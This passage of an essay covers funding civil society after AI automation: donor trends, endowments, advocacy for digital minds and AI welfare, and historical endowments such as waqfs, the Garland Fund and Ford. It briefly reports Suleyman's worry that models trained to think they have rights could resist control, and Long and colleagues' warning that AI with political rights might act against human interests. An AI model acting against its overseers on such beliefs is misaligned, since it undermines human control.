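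Fewer households give to charity, too. Indiana University's Lilly Family School of Philanthropy found that 66% of American households gave in 2000 and just under 50% in 2018. Total giving kept growing because richer donors gave more, so charities as a group now depend on fewer people. The annual *Giving USA* report estimated total giving at about $590 billion for 2024, of which foundations gave 19%, up from roughly a tenth in 2000.

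Gifts are also a small part of nonprofits' income. In 2016, according to the Urban Institute, American charities got about half of their income from private fees such as tuition and hospital bills, nearly a third from government, and about a seventh from gifts. Hospitals and universities dominate those totals, and campaign groups usually rely much more on donors. Government money can disappear quickly. In an Urban Institute survey, about a third of nonprofits reported that the government had cut, delayed or stopped some of their funding in early 2025.

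This decline happened without automation, so it cannot show what automation will do. But it does show that the fourth channel, dependence on rich donors or the state, is already operating. Priya Shanker, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2026, argues that nonprofits, universities and the media also face a crisis of legitimacy, with critics on all sides seeing them as captured by elites or by ideology. Grants cannot make people trust what a newsroom publishes, even if they keep it open. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, expect economic trends in media and technology to weaken reliable news sources further.

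### Why civil society might hold up

AI could make the work of opposition much cheaper. A small group that once needed ten lawyers to read a million pages of company documents might need one lawyer and some software. Volunteers could translate leaflets, compare government contracts or draft a complaint in an afternoon. If costs fell by 80%, a group that had lost 60% of its income could do twice as much as before.

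That calculation works best for investigation and worst for mobilising people. Companies and ministries get the same tools, so cheaper research may only lead both sides to produce more documents, while courts still have a limited number of judges. Petitions and letters influence officials partly because they take effort. People in Kananga, for example, gave up a day's income to be heard. If anyone can produce 100,000 convincing letters overnight, officials have good reason to ignore them. A group that depends on one company's models would also be in an awkward position if it wanted to sue the company, although models that anyone can download and run would reduce this problem.

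People who lose their economic value can keep their political power. American politicians are reluctant to cut pensioners' benefits, even though most pensioners no longer work. Pensioners also sustain AARP, which campaigns for older people and has about 38 million members. It earns more from licensing its name to insurers and other companies than from dues. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, says more generally that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People who had lost their jobs in a booming economy might use that power angrily. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that they could prevent the boom altogether.

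This is the best of the replies, and it is strong evidence against the idea that people without jobs must be politically helpless. But pensioners gained their political influence in a society where most voters were workers who expected to grow old, and where courts, parties and newspapers kept elections meaningful. Votes protect civil society only while elections are fair, which depends partly on civil society monitoring them. If fair elections and civil society weakened together, the pensioners' example would be less reassuring.

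Unions could revive as well. According to Futurism, Sarita Gupta, a vice-president of the Ford Foundation, thinks AI is creating an opportunity for the labour movement because it threatens so many kinds of worker at once. That may well be true for a decade or so, while employers still need people. Laws that unions win in those years could outlast their bargaining power. A Spanish law of 2021, for example, requires companies to tell employees' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions, though it will help only as long as there are employees to represent.

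The new AI donors could easily replace the money charities lose from small donors, but they could not replace the independence that charities get from having thousands of donors instead of one.

### Who would still have money of their own?

Some churches, universities, unions and state funds already have large reserves that do not depend on next year's wages. In a 2019 complaint, a former employee said the investment fund of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints held about $100 billion. American university endowments held roughly $870 billion in 2024, though donors have tied much of it to particular purposes. The labour researcher Chris Bohner estimates that American unions had net assets of nearly $30 billion in 2020, which they had built up while losing members. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil income, is worth over $1.7 trillion.

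To act as a counterweight, an organisation with such reserves also has to be able to fight a government and a dominant AI company without ruining itself.

| Holder | Could it oppose its own government? | Could it oppose a dominant AI company? |
|---|---|---|
| Churches | Yes, with strong legal protection in many democracies | Yes, mostly on matters close to their teaching |
| Universities | With difficulty, because they need research grants and student aid | Sometimes, though many want the company's money or computing power |
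| Unions with reserves | Yes, though many members work for the state | Yes, while they still have members to act for |
| Sovereign wealth funds | No, because the government owns them | Yes, as shareholders, if the government agrees |
| New fortunes | Only if the owner's businesses can survive retaliation | Rarely, if the fortune consists of that company's shares |
| Older foundations | Yes, within the limits of tax and charity law | Yes, because their investments are usually spread widely |

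Older foundations, churches and unions do best on both tests. Churches have members as well as money, which makes them harder to dismiss than a board of trustees, but few would want to spend decades arguing about computing contracts. Unions are the most likely to want to do this, but they have the least money. At a 5% payout, reserves of $30 billion would give the whole American labour movement $1.5 billion a year, much of which would go on ordinary services to members.

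That leaves foundations such as Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett and Packard, which Shanker thinks new donors are too quick to dismiss. They have decades of experience supporting whole networks of organisations. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, announced a joint $500 million programme called Humanity AI to give the public more say over the technology. None of them owes its fortune to an AI company.

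Investigation and litigation are also cheap relative to these endowments. ProPublica, one of the largest nonprofit investigative newsrooms in the United States, spends roughly $50 million a year. A foundation with $20 billion that pays out 5% a year could fund twenty newsrooms of that size. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to stop Americans from challenging a government or an AI company after the transition. A more plausible obstacle is that too few funders will take the risk, particularly if governments pressure the few large foundations that try.

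The argument for new endowments is therefore weaker than its supporters might hope, at least in the United States. Small gifts and union dues will probably become scarcer if wages fall. A new foundation could replace that money, but it would have no members who can strike or vote. As a funder, it would join older foundations that already have some of the independence it is meant to have.

The case is stronger in many poor countries, which have few large foundations of their own and whose campaign groups and independent media often depend on foreign grants. If local wages fell and foreign governments kept cutting aid, many of those groups would have nobody else to ask. Money might not be enough to save them, since some governments restrict foreign funding. But a lasting endowment that could reach them would fill a gap that Ford and the Latter-day Saints are unlikely to fill on their own.

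## Who would speak for digital minds and others without a vote?

Unions, churches and campaign groups mostly act for people who can join them, and politicians answer mainly to people who can vote. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger argued that philanthropy has a special role in helping those who can do neither. Children who need a malaria vaccine have no member of Congress to call and too little money to interest a drug company. People who would move to a city if it built more homes cannot vote in its council elections, and farm animals have no votes or money.

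Berger's organisation funds all three causes, so this was partly a defence of its own work. Reich replied that lasting solutions need a capable state, which makes charity abroad worthwhile but second best. That reply works better for people than for animals. Children with malaria are citizens of some country, and its government could one day take over the vaccine programme. Chickens have no government of their own, and Reich accepted that his framework does not easily extend to them. Digital minds could be in the same position, possibly in far greater numbers.

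### Why the question could grow after the transition

A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Most people think a dog has moral status and a car does not. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will have moral status by about 2035. An AI system might have it because the system is conscious, meaning that being that system feels like something, or because it is "robustly agentic", which roughly means that it can plan and reason in pursuit of its own goals.

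Either route assumes that the capacity is enough for moral status, that some kind of computation is enough for the capacity, and that AI systems will soon perform that computation. Someone who gave each of these three assumptions an even chance, independently of the others, would put the chance that all three are true at about 12%. Long and colleagues give no figure and claim only that the possibility is serious enough to justify precautions now, if they take few resources.

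The number of digital minds could grow very quickly. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly. If a million digital minds doubled in number every year, they would outnumber 100 million people in under seven years. They could also live cheaply, since they would not need food or housing. Their owners might delete them as readily as they copied them, and run a more profitable version on the same machines.

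Familiar principles of fairness would then cause problems. Suppose a country of 100 million people spends $2 trillion a year on a basic income, which comes to $20,000 each. If 900 million digital minds have an equal claim to that money, everyone gets $2,000. A digital mind might live well on that, but a person could not survive on it. If the digital minds could also vote, humans would be a tenth of the electorate. Shulman and Bostrom think a society could reasonably limit copying, or make people who copy themselves share one vote with their copies. Human societies would probably adopt similar rules if people could produce a baby every few minutes.

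Shulman and Bostrom think a compromise could serve both sides extremely well. If digital minds received 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%, humans might still be far richer than today, because the economy would be so much larger. The hard part is making sure the stronger side keeps to the agreement. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between an individual who gets more well-being from a resource than any human could and a crowd that outweighs humans only by its size. The difference matters for ethics, but a large enough crowd would bankrupt a benefits system whichever kind of mind it contained.

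People might also depend on these systems by then. Long and colleagues compare this to factory farming, where people have been slow to accept the evidence that animals suffer, partly because they rely on the industry. They cite research in which people who stopped eating meat, even for reasons unrelated to ethics, became more likely to think that animals matter morally. If the economy ran on AI labour, people would have a much stronger reason to avoid asking whether AI systems matter morally than meat-eaters have to avoid asking the same about animals.

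Better science might not settle the dispute. Doctors learn about pain partly by asking patients, but a language model learns to talk about feelings from human writing and its developer's training, so its reports may be less reliable. Anthropic trains Claude on a document that calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, argues that Claude's expressions of uncertainty are therefore not evidence of anything. That seems right, but denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be no better as evidence. Suleyman also thinks consciousness probably requires a living body, and people who agree will not change their minds because a chip behaves like a brain.

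*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) has the most detailed forecasts, based on a survey of 67 people in early 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system with subjective experience and a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a human's.

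The median respondent gave a 20% chance that a digital mind would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The median chance that one would arrive before artificial general intelligence was 27.5%. Assuming that the first digital mind was created by 2040 through machine learning, respondents gave a median forecast that digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years.

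Most respondents had some connection to effective altruism, AI safety or similar communities that take digital minds seriously, which may have raised the estimates. But a broader survey of 582 AI researchers gave fairly similar odds. Their median estimates for AI systems with subjective experience were 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The forecast of a billion humans' worth within five years has no such check. It could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, since nobody knows what kind of system would be conscious or what it would cost to run.

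### Why voters, markets and companies might look away

Digital minds will have no votes unless human voters give them some, and voters would have a good reason not to, since sharing a basic income with more recipients could leave less for each. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected moderate public support for basic protection from harm within a decade of the first digital mind, but little support for full civil rights. Expert agreement might not persuade people. In an earlier survey that Caviola and Saad describe, most participants doubted that certain very humanlike AI systems would experience very much, even when asked to imagine that all the relevant experts were sure those systems had experiences.

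The schemes that best protect people from concentrated wealth could make voters less sympathetic to digital minds, because sharing the gains from AI would make the whole electorate owners of AI labour. If all citizens lived on dividends from AI companies, they would all lose money when those companies had to treat their systems better. Suppose a limit on how hard companies could work their systems cut a $30,000 annual dividend by a tenth. Each voter would lose $3,000 a year, and so would have a financial reason to believe that the systems felt nothing.

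Companies compete for customers, and a digital mind that owns nothing can't buy anything. A company that let its systems refuse work would have higher costs than a rival that did not. Some buyers might pay extra for kinder treatment of AI systems, as some do for free-range eggs, but their sympathy would probably go to AI companions with names and voices. Long and colleagues note that an image generator or a trading system could be conscious without anybody recognising it.

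AI companies would have the most to lose from strong protections. They own the systems, control outsiders' access to them, and train them in how to talk about themselves. Long and colleagues worry that companies and governments that profit from AI will present concern for its welfare as fringe and unserious. Some firms could also profit when people credit AI with feelings it lacks, because lonely customers may pay more for a companion they believe loves them.

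A funder with no customers or voters to please could pay for work that these groups have little reason to support. That might include tests for consciousness designed outside AI companies, independent inspections of how companies train and use their models, and lawyers to draft protections. The work might have to continue for decades before it became popular. Older foundations could fund it too, but none of the largest seems to have made digital minds a priority, so the case for new money is stronger here than for newsrooms or privacy lawsuits.

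Digital minds might not always need outside funders. Unlike animals, they could argue their own case, and if the law let them own property, they could hire their own lawyers. A foundation would be most useful before then, when they might already have interests but could not yet defend them.

### What donors have achieved for farm animals

Farm animal advocacy is the best available test of how far donors can advance a cause whose beneficiaries cannot vote, pay or speak. Farm animal groups spend perhaps $200 million to $300 million a year worldwide, much of it from Coefficient Giving. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, so that comes to about a third of a cent per animal.

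Even so, they have changed how large companies treat some animals. Starting in 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded campaigns that pressed supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The share of American laying hens living outside cages rose from about 6% in 2015 to about 40% by 2024. In a flock of around 300 million, that is roughly 100 million more cage-free hens at any one time.

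Voters, as well as donors, have helped protect farm animals. In 2018 about 63% of California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, along with pork and veal from tightly confined animals. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the pork industry's challenge to the law. Voters may neglect a group in ordinary elections but still protect it when asked about it directly. It took money to get the measure on the ballot and defend it in court.

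The record is much worse where better treatment costs more. Going cage-free raises the price of eggs modestly, but slower-growing breeds and more space make chicken meat considerably more expensive. Many American food companies have fallen far behind on their promises to improve conditions for chickens raised for meat. In Europe, 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, and the European Commission promised to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023 but missed its deadline. The number of chickens people eat has kept growing.

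If the same pattern held for digital minds, donors might win rules against the cruellest and least profitable practices but have little effect on how much the economy used digital minds. Those rules could still matter a great deal if there were billions of them.

The farm-animal movement also relies heavily on a few living donors, who can change their minds. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several areas, including wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, describes the foundation as apparently open to funding digital minds again. A research group with two years of savings might not have survived the gap. An endowment of its own would have protected such a group from a donor's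 change of mind, but its trustees could still have changed theirs.

### Rules, laws and money in 2026

Anthropic has gone further than its main rivals in treating the question as open. Since 12 November its usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. The policy still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic enforces the ban through a feature from August 2025 that lets some models end a conversation, but it has not published how often they do so (Goa, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, 2026).

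The rule probably costs Anthropic very little, since it restricts a few abusive customers and leaves the company free to train, copy and sell its models as before. It shows that an AI company may take precautions when they are cheap. Nobody has yet seen what such a company would do if treating its models better cost a tenth of its revenue.

Suleyman thinks that companies shouldn't treat models as having feelings, preferences or rights. He objects, for example, to Anthropic's "retirement interview" with an old model, Claude Opus 3, after which the company gave the model a blog. He mainly fears that AI systems trained to believe they may have rights will be much harder to control. Microsoft will not adopt similar measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

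This worry does not depend on whether AI is conscious. A system with no feelings could still act on a trained belief that its makers were wronging it. But Suleyman objects mostly to how companies train and present their models, which leaves an independent funder plenty to do. For example, researchers can investigate whether AI systems have experiences without training any of them to demand rights.

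American legislators have mostly moved to rule out AI rights in advance. Since 2022, members of twelve state legislatures have introduced bills that deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them non-conscious or do something similar. Four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an analysis of these bills. Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026. The sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Such bills have support in both parties. A Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, proposed Kentucky's bill and also wants to stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

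Denying AI legal personhood does not rule out protecting it. Idaho's law denies personhood to AI and animals in the same sentence, yet the state still punishes cruelty to animals. Nor does legal personhood depend on having feelings, since companies are legal persons. A law declaring that AI cannot be conscious is more troubling, because legislators have no way of knowing that. A later legislature could repeal any of these laws, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in describing them all as closing the question permanently. But somebody would have to organise and pay for the repeal campaign.

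Only a few donors pay for work on digital minds, and nobody appears to publish a total. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund formed the Digital Sentience Consortium, which funds research fellowships, career changes and applied projects. Longview's 2026 round offered up to $2 million for a project and $55,000 to $150,000 a year for research fellows, according to the grant listing *Longview Digital Minds*. The Astera Institute, a science funder, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligence. That research could eventually help people judge AI systems, but it is not advocacy for those systems.

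AI safety is much better funded. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. An endowment of $1 billion would be 0.25% of Berger's $400 billion estimate for all the new AI philanthropy. At a 5% payout, it would provide $50 million a year, enough for 25 of Longview's largest grants. One donor could give that much and permanently change the field, for better or worse.

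### Should this money wait?

The strongest reason to spend soon is that people may decide early how to treat digital minds. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* summarises a 2025 paper in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect rapid AI progress to force decisions that will be hard to reverse, including how to treat digital beings. Caviola and Saad's respondents expected companies in a few powerful countries, especially the United States and China, to make most of the early digital minds. Rules written in those countries, before an industry depended on how digital minds are treated, could affect most of the digital minds made later.

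Animal campaigners have found it much easier to act early. Washington and California banned octopus farming in 2024, before either state had a commercial octopus farm, so no farmer there stood to lose a business. Campaigners for hens have had to fight an established industry for decades. If the population of digital minds grew to the equivalent of a billion humans in five years, a foundation with a 5% payout and steady assets would spend only a quarter of its endowment's value in that time.

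Caviola and Saad suggest that donors may have reason to prioritise work that mainly improves outcomes after artificial general intelligence arrives. That work may still need funding early, because a law passed in 2028 might do more for digital minds in 2050 than a grant made in 2049. Donors also have reason to keep some money for later, since early rules will contain mistakes and need enforcing. Campaigners have spent years checking whether companies kept their promises about eggs, and checking on AI companies could take longer. A donor who cared mainly about digital minds should probably spend most of the money in the next decade or so and keep a smaller fund for enforcement and for evidence that nobody has yet.

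A permanent fund could also keep promoting a mistaken view. The Pioneer Fund, founded in New York in 1937 to promote eugenics, still funded research on race and intelligence decades after most scientists had rejected its founders' ideas. A fund for AI rights might likewise keep demanding benefits for machines after good evidence showed that they felt nothing. That money might otherwise have helped people or animals, and Long and colleagues warn that giving AI systems political rights could let them act against human interests. A founder could reduce the risk by directing the fund to find out which beings matter and protect them, without specifying those beings in advance.

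Owning AI shares would add a conflict of interest. If courts decided that AI systems deserved rest or pay, a foundation with AI shares could lose a large part of its endowment, and the beings it was meant to help might have no way to complain. One way to limit such conflicts is to give the shares away. According to the grants platform Manifund, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures by default donate the shares they receive from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation would have to give away nearly everything it owns to follow the same policy.

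## Have endowed institutions checked power in the past, and what ended them?

People have been setting money aside for the distant future for well over a thousand years. Some of their endowments were far larger, relative to the economies around them, than anything the AI donors are likely to build. None closely resembles a foundation that owns shares in an AI company. But rulers have often had to deal with large pools of wealth outside their control, and historians know a good deal about how they responded.

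### The waqf

A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law. In the classical form, which took shape from about 755, a Muslim owner permanently gave up land or buildings, and the rent paid for a service such as a school, a fountain or a hospital. The founder wrote a deed that fixed the purpose, a caretaker carried it out, and a local judge supervised. Timur Kuran's *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law* (2001) cites an estimate that the Ottoman Empire had roughly 20,000 waqfs at the end of the eighteenth century, with a combined income equal to a third of the state's revenue. In Istanbul, a city of about 700,000, their soup kitchens fed up to 30,000 people a day.

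Owners gave up this property partly out of piety and partly to protect it. Rulers often seized private wealth, especially from officials who had fallen out of favour, but they hesitated to touch a waqf because people considered its property sacred. A founder could become the first caretaker, hire relatives and choose a successor. The caretaker of a family waqf normally kept 10 to 15% of its income. The public also benefited. Of the Ottoman waqfs registered in the eighteenth century, 18% were purely charitable, 75% served both the founder's family and outsiders, and 7% served only the family.

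The protection usually worked. In the two and a half centuries before 1517, at least six of Egypt's Mamluk rulers tried to confiscate major waqfs and mostly failed because judges resisted. In the 1470s the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II took over scores of waqfs to pay for his army and public works, and turned hundreds of their villages into state property. This caused so much resentment that his son, Bayezid II, gave the land back.

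Waqfs held a great deal of wealth that the sultan could not easily seize, but Kuran (2013) argues in *Institutional Roots of Authoritarian Rule in the Middle East* that their own rules kept them from becoming a real check on his power. A waqf's deed did not allow its caretaker to move money from a school to a campaign against a tax. Waqfs generally could not pool their resources either. If thieves kept stealing a school's supplies, its caretaker could petition the state for help but could not form an association with other schools to demand better policing. In western Europe, by contrast, universities, guilds and self-governing cities could change their own rules and join forces against a king.

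The people who used a waqf's services had no say in running it and no right to see its accounts. Of the 1,544 waqf lawsuits Kuran examined from seventeenth-century Istanbul, only six accused a caretaker of mismanagement or fraud, and current or former waqf officials brought all six. Kuran thinks early Muslim rulers had good reason to want these restrictions, which let officials protect their wealth without gaining a base for opposition. If he is right, waqfs were safe from rulers partly because they did not threaten them.

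The fixed terms of waqf deeds also helped end the system. Someone who endowed an inn on a trade route could not know that merchants would use a different road two centuries later. Caretakers found ways around outdated deeds, but they needed a judge's permission, which encouraged bribery and made waqfs look corrupt as well as inefficient. By the nineteenth century, reforming governments could take over waqf property without much fear of seeming impious. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II created a ministry that brought the major waqfs under central control. Soon after independence, Greece's new government expropriated waqf land covering about a third of the country. Modern waqfs can govern themselves much as other charities do, but civil society in the Middle East is still weak. In *The Islamic Waqf's Long Civic Shadow*, Kuran (2023) thinks one reason is that people need more than a century to develop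 the skills for it.

That larger claim is hard to test, because Middle Eastern states differed from European ones in many other ways. Indonesia also provides a counterexample. Landowners there put land into waqfs in the 1960s to keep it out of a land reform. Broadstreet's *Religion and Political Economy in History (Part III)* reports that places with more of these waqfs had stronger Islamist parties and more local sharia laws decades later. The money supported Islamic schools and increased the power of the religious leaders who ran them. An endowment can evidently build political power when the people it supports are free to organise, though in Indonesia it did so for one religious movement, which is different from making rulers answerable to everyone.

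### The English monasteries

Around 1530, England and Wales had more than 800 monasteries, nunneries and friaries, which by common estimates owned about a quarter of the land. They gave alms, ran hospitals and lodged travellers, and about thirty abbots sat in the House of Lords. Although they also had popular support, Henry VIII closed them all between 1536 and 1541.

The monasteries put up little resistance as institutions. Most had already accepted Henry as head of the Church in place of the pope, and the government executed Carthusian monks who refused. Closing monasteries also had a precedent, since in the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey, Henry's chief minister, had the pope's permission to shut about thirty small ones and used their wealth to pay for new colleges. In 1535 royal commissioners surveyed the Church's income, and the next year Parliament closed the houses with incomes below £200 a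 year.

Ordinary people fought harder for the monasteries than most abbots did. In the autumn of 1536, some 30,000 people in the north of England joined a rebellion called the Pilgrimage of Grace, partly to save them. Henry VIII's commanders made promises, and the rebels went home. After further unrest the following year, the government executed around 200 people. It then pressed the larger houses to surrender one at a time. It gave pensions to monks who cooperated, and in 1539 it hanged three abbots who held out.

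The Crown quickly sold much of the land to pay for wars. Monks had not been allowed to sell it, so the closures created a new market for it, according to *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2021). Heldring and colleagues found that the affected parishes later had higher farm yields, more innovation and more industry than others. This suggests that permanently keeping land off the market had held the economy back, although paupers who had lived on the monks' alms lost that support.

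The sales also made the seizure permanent. When Henry's Catholic daughter Mary restored the pope's authority in 1554, she had to let the new owners keep the land, because many were powerful and plenty were Catholics themselves. Bayezid could return the villages his father had seized because the state still held them. If a modern government took an endowment's shares and distributed them to voters, millions of people would have a reason to oppose giving them back.

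### German foundations and the inflation

The German government ruined many foundations in the 1920s without intending to close any. Adam (2016), in *Der Anteil der Staatsanleihen an der Finanzierung staatlicher Haushalte*, traces this to a law meant to keep their money safe. Foundations had to hold investments that the state considered secure enough for orphans' savings, which in practice meant government bonds paying 3 or 4%. By 1914, foundations and a few other bodies under the same rule had put nearly 50 billion marks into such bonds. When a bond matured, they exchanged it for another, so the state never had to repay the loan.

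From 1916, during the First World War, the German government pressed foundations to put their cash into war bonds and to exchange their older bonds and mortgages for them. State and city officials managed many smaller foundations and could hardly refuse their employer. Other managers thought war bonds were a good deal, since they paid 5% and counted as equally safe. The University of Tübingen put about 70% of its endowment into war bonds. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's leading scientific research organisation, invested about half of its 24 million marks in them.

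Inflation then destroyed the currency. By November 1923 one American dollar was worth 4.2 trillion marks. A law of 1925 settled the old bonds at 2.5% of their face value, or 12.5% for long-standing holders willing to wait thirty years. Foundations asked for an exemption, and the government refused. The old mark had already lost practically all its value before this law, which determined how much the state would give back, though Adam puts much of the blame on the law.

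The Kaiser Wilhelm Society paid for almost all of its work from its own endowment until the end of the First World War. Afterwards it was left with 600,000 marks and, like many schools, universities and museums, needed government subsidies. When the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants in 1933, the order also covered the society's institutes that got more than half of their money from the state.

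Some foundations survived, and *Stiftungen als Teil städtischer Fürsorgesysteme in Deutschland, 1871–1945* (Werner, 2015) questions the usual story of general collapse. The foundations' assets made a great difference. The Fugger family's almshouses in Augsburg, which date from 1521, had income from forests and still house poor residents. The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which owned an optics company, came through the inflation well. The Soviet zone authorities expropriated its factories in Jena in 1948, but it carried on from West Germany.

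### A fund that spent itself out

None of these endowments did much to restrain a government. The American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund, is a much better example. It had about a million dollars and was not meant to last. Charles Garland, a young critic of capitalism, first refused his inheritance, then gave it away through the fund, which operated from 1922 to 1941. He wanted the money "distributed as fast as it can be put into reliable hands".

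The historian John Fabian Witt finds that the Garland Fund, rather than the vastly richer Rockefeller charities, supported the most important causes of its time, according to *The Radical Fund*, Publishers Weekly's review of his book. The fund helped pay for the defence of immigrants arrested in mass raids and of John Scopes, a teacher prosecuted for teaching evolution. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, Witt (2025) adds that it supported the thinkers who developed the ideas behind the Wagner Act of 1935, which gave most private-sector workers a legal right to bargain collectively. The fund spent most of its money on newspapers, magazines, publishing and research to counter the commercial press, but Witt doubts that this part of its plan could have worked.

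The fund is best known for a grant to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading Black civil rights organisation. The grant started the campaign of lawsuits that led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools. The fund closed thirteen years before that ruling.

The political scientist Megan Ming Francis (2019), in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that this success had a drawback. In the 1910s and 1920s the NAACP focused most on stopping lynching and mob violence. Francis read its board minutes from 1911 to 1940 and found that racial violence got the most attention every year until 1931, when education began to replace it. She attributes the change to the Garland Fund and calls it "movement capture", meaning that a funder uses its money to change what a movement works on.

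The correspondence between the two organisations is her best evidence. Garland had told the fund not to control its grantees, and at first it only considered applications it received. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP and was the only Black member of the fund's board, advised it in 1924 to put anti-lynching work first. In 1929 the board stopped taking applications and began choosing its own projects. A plan from that year would have given the NAACP about $300,000, including $10,000 for work on lynching.

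The next plan cut the total to $100,000, dropped lynching, and proposed lawsuits over schools, railway carriages, juries and housing. Morris Ernst, the fund's treasurer, had been demanding an outline, and when the NAACP's Walter White finally sent it, he told Ernst, "I have no pride of authorship". The fund's board approved the grant six to five. Then the Depression shrank the fund's investments. With only $10,000 approved for the work, the NAACP's lawyer decided in 1934 to concentrate on schools.

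Witt reads the same history differently. He thinks the lawsuits were part of a larger plan to give Black workers the education and legal protection they needed to organise, and to bring more public money into their communities. He once suggested that the NAACP had really co-opted the fund. In Balkinization's *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he says the labour and civil-rights groups that met through the fund changed one another, so it was neither capture nor co-optation.

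Judging by the letters, the NAACP probably would not have chosen this programme if the grant had come without conditions. But Francis probably overstates how much the NAACP changed course. Walter White lobbied Congress for anti-lynching laws throughout the 1930s, so the grant redirected the lawyers more than the whole organisation. Johnson also sat on the committee that wrote the plans, though as its only Black member he may have had little room to object.

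A closing date did not prevent capture. The fund had so much influence because the NAACP had nobody else to ask. Until then, the NAACP had received no foundation money and no gift of $1,000 or more. If other independent money becomes scarce after the AI transition, the foundations that remain will have the same hold over the groups they support. A new foundation would be valuable because of that scarcity, but its conditions would also be harder to refuse.

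In *What Money Can Do*, Dudziak (2025) hopes that today's wealthy will not copy the Garland Fund. She prefers the example of Charles Feeney, who made billions from duty-free shops and gave it all away without a master plan. Giving this way would leave more decisions to recipients, though the donor would still have to choose them.

### The Ford Foundation and the Tax Reform Act of 1969

Henry Ford and his son Edsel set up the Ford Foundation in 1936. By the 1960s it was the largest foundation in the United States and had begun to take political risks. In 1967 it gave the Cleveland branch of the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil-rights group, a grant that partly paid for voter registration. A few months later Cleveland elected Carl Stokes, who became the first Black mayor of a major American city. The foundation also backed an experiment that gave neighbourhood boards in New York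 more control over schools, which led to a bitter teachers' strike. After Robert Kennedy's assassination in 1968, it gave study and travel grants to eight of his former aides.

These grants came at a bad time. Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, had been investigating foundations since 1961, mostly because rich families were using them to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. Politicians who cared little about tax now had reasons of their own to join in, and the Tax Reform Act of 1969 dealt with both kinds of complaint:

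- Foundations had to pay out a minimum amount each year, which was the origin of today's 5% rule, and to pay tax on their investment income.
- The Act banned most financial dealings between a foundation and its donors. It also stopped foundations controlling companies, generally by limiting a foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting shares between them.
- Foundations could no longer lobby, and they could fund voter registration only through nonpartisan groups working in at least five states.

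The Senate Finance Committee also wanted to limit the life of American foundations to forty years, but the full Senate removed that clause.

The Act still allowed foundations to pay for lawsuits, and Ford did so on a large scale. In 1968 it had given $2.2 million to start the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund (MALDEF). From 1970 it supported new public-interest law firms, including the Natural Resources Defense Council. These firms are nonprofits that sue on behalf of people who could not otherwise afford it. Ford asked former presidents of the American Bar Association to advise on the grants, which made the grants harder to attack as radical. In October 1970 the tax authorities announced they were reconsidering whether such firms counted as charities, but after protests they backed down within weeks.

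Some of these groups had a lasting effect. In 1982 MALDEF won *Plyler v. Doe*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that states could not deny free schooling to children in the country illegally. But political pressure on Ford also affected the groups it funded. After Texas politicians complained, Ford pressed MALDEF to move its head office out of the state. Francis cites earlier research by Robert Allen, who argued that Ford's money tamed CORE by moving it from Black power towards Black capitalism.

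The stock market hurt the Ford Foundation's budget more than Congress did. By the mid-1970s, poor returns and heavy spending had reduced the foundation's assets to roughly half of their value a decade earlier, and it had to cut its grants sharply.

### Lawyers under apartheid

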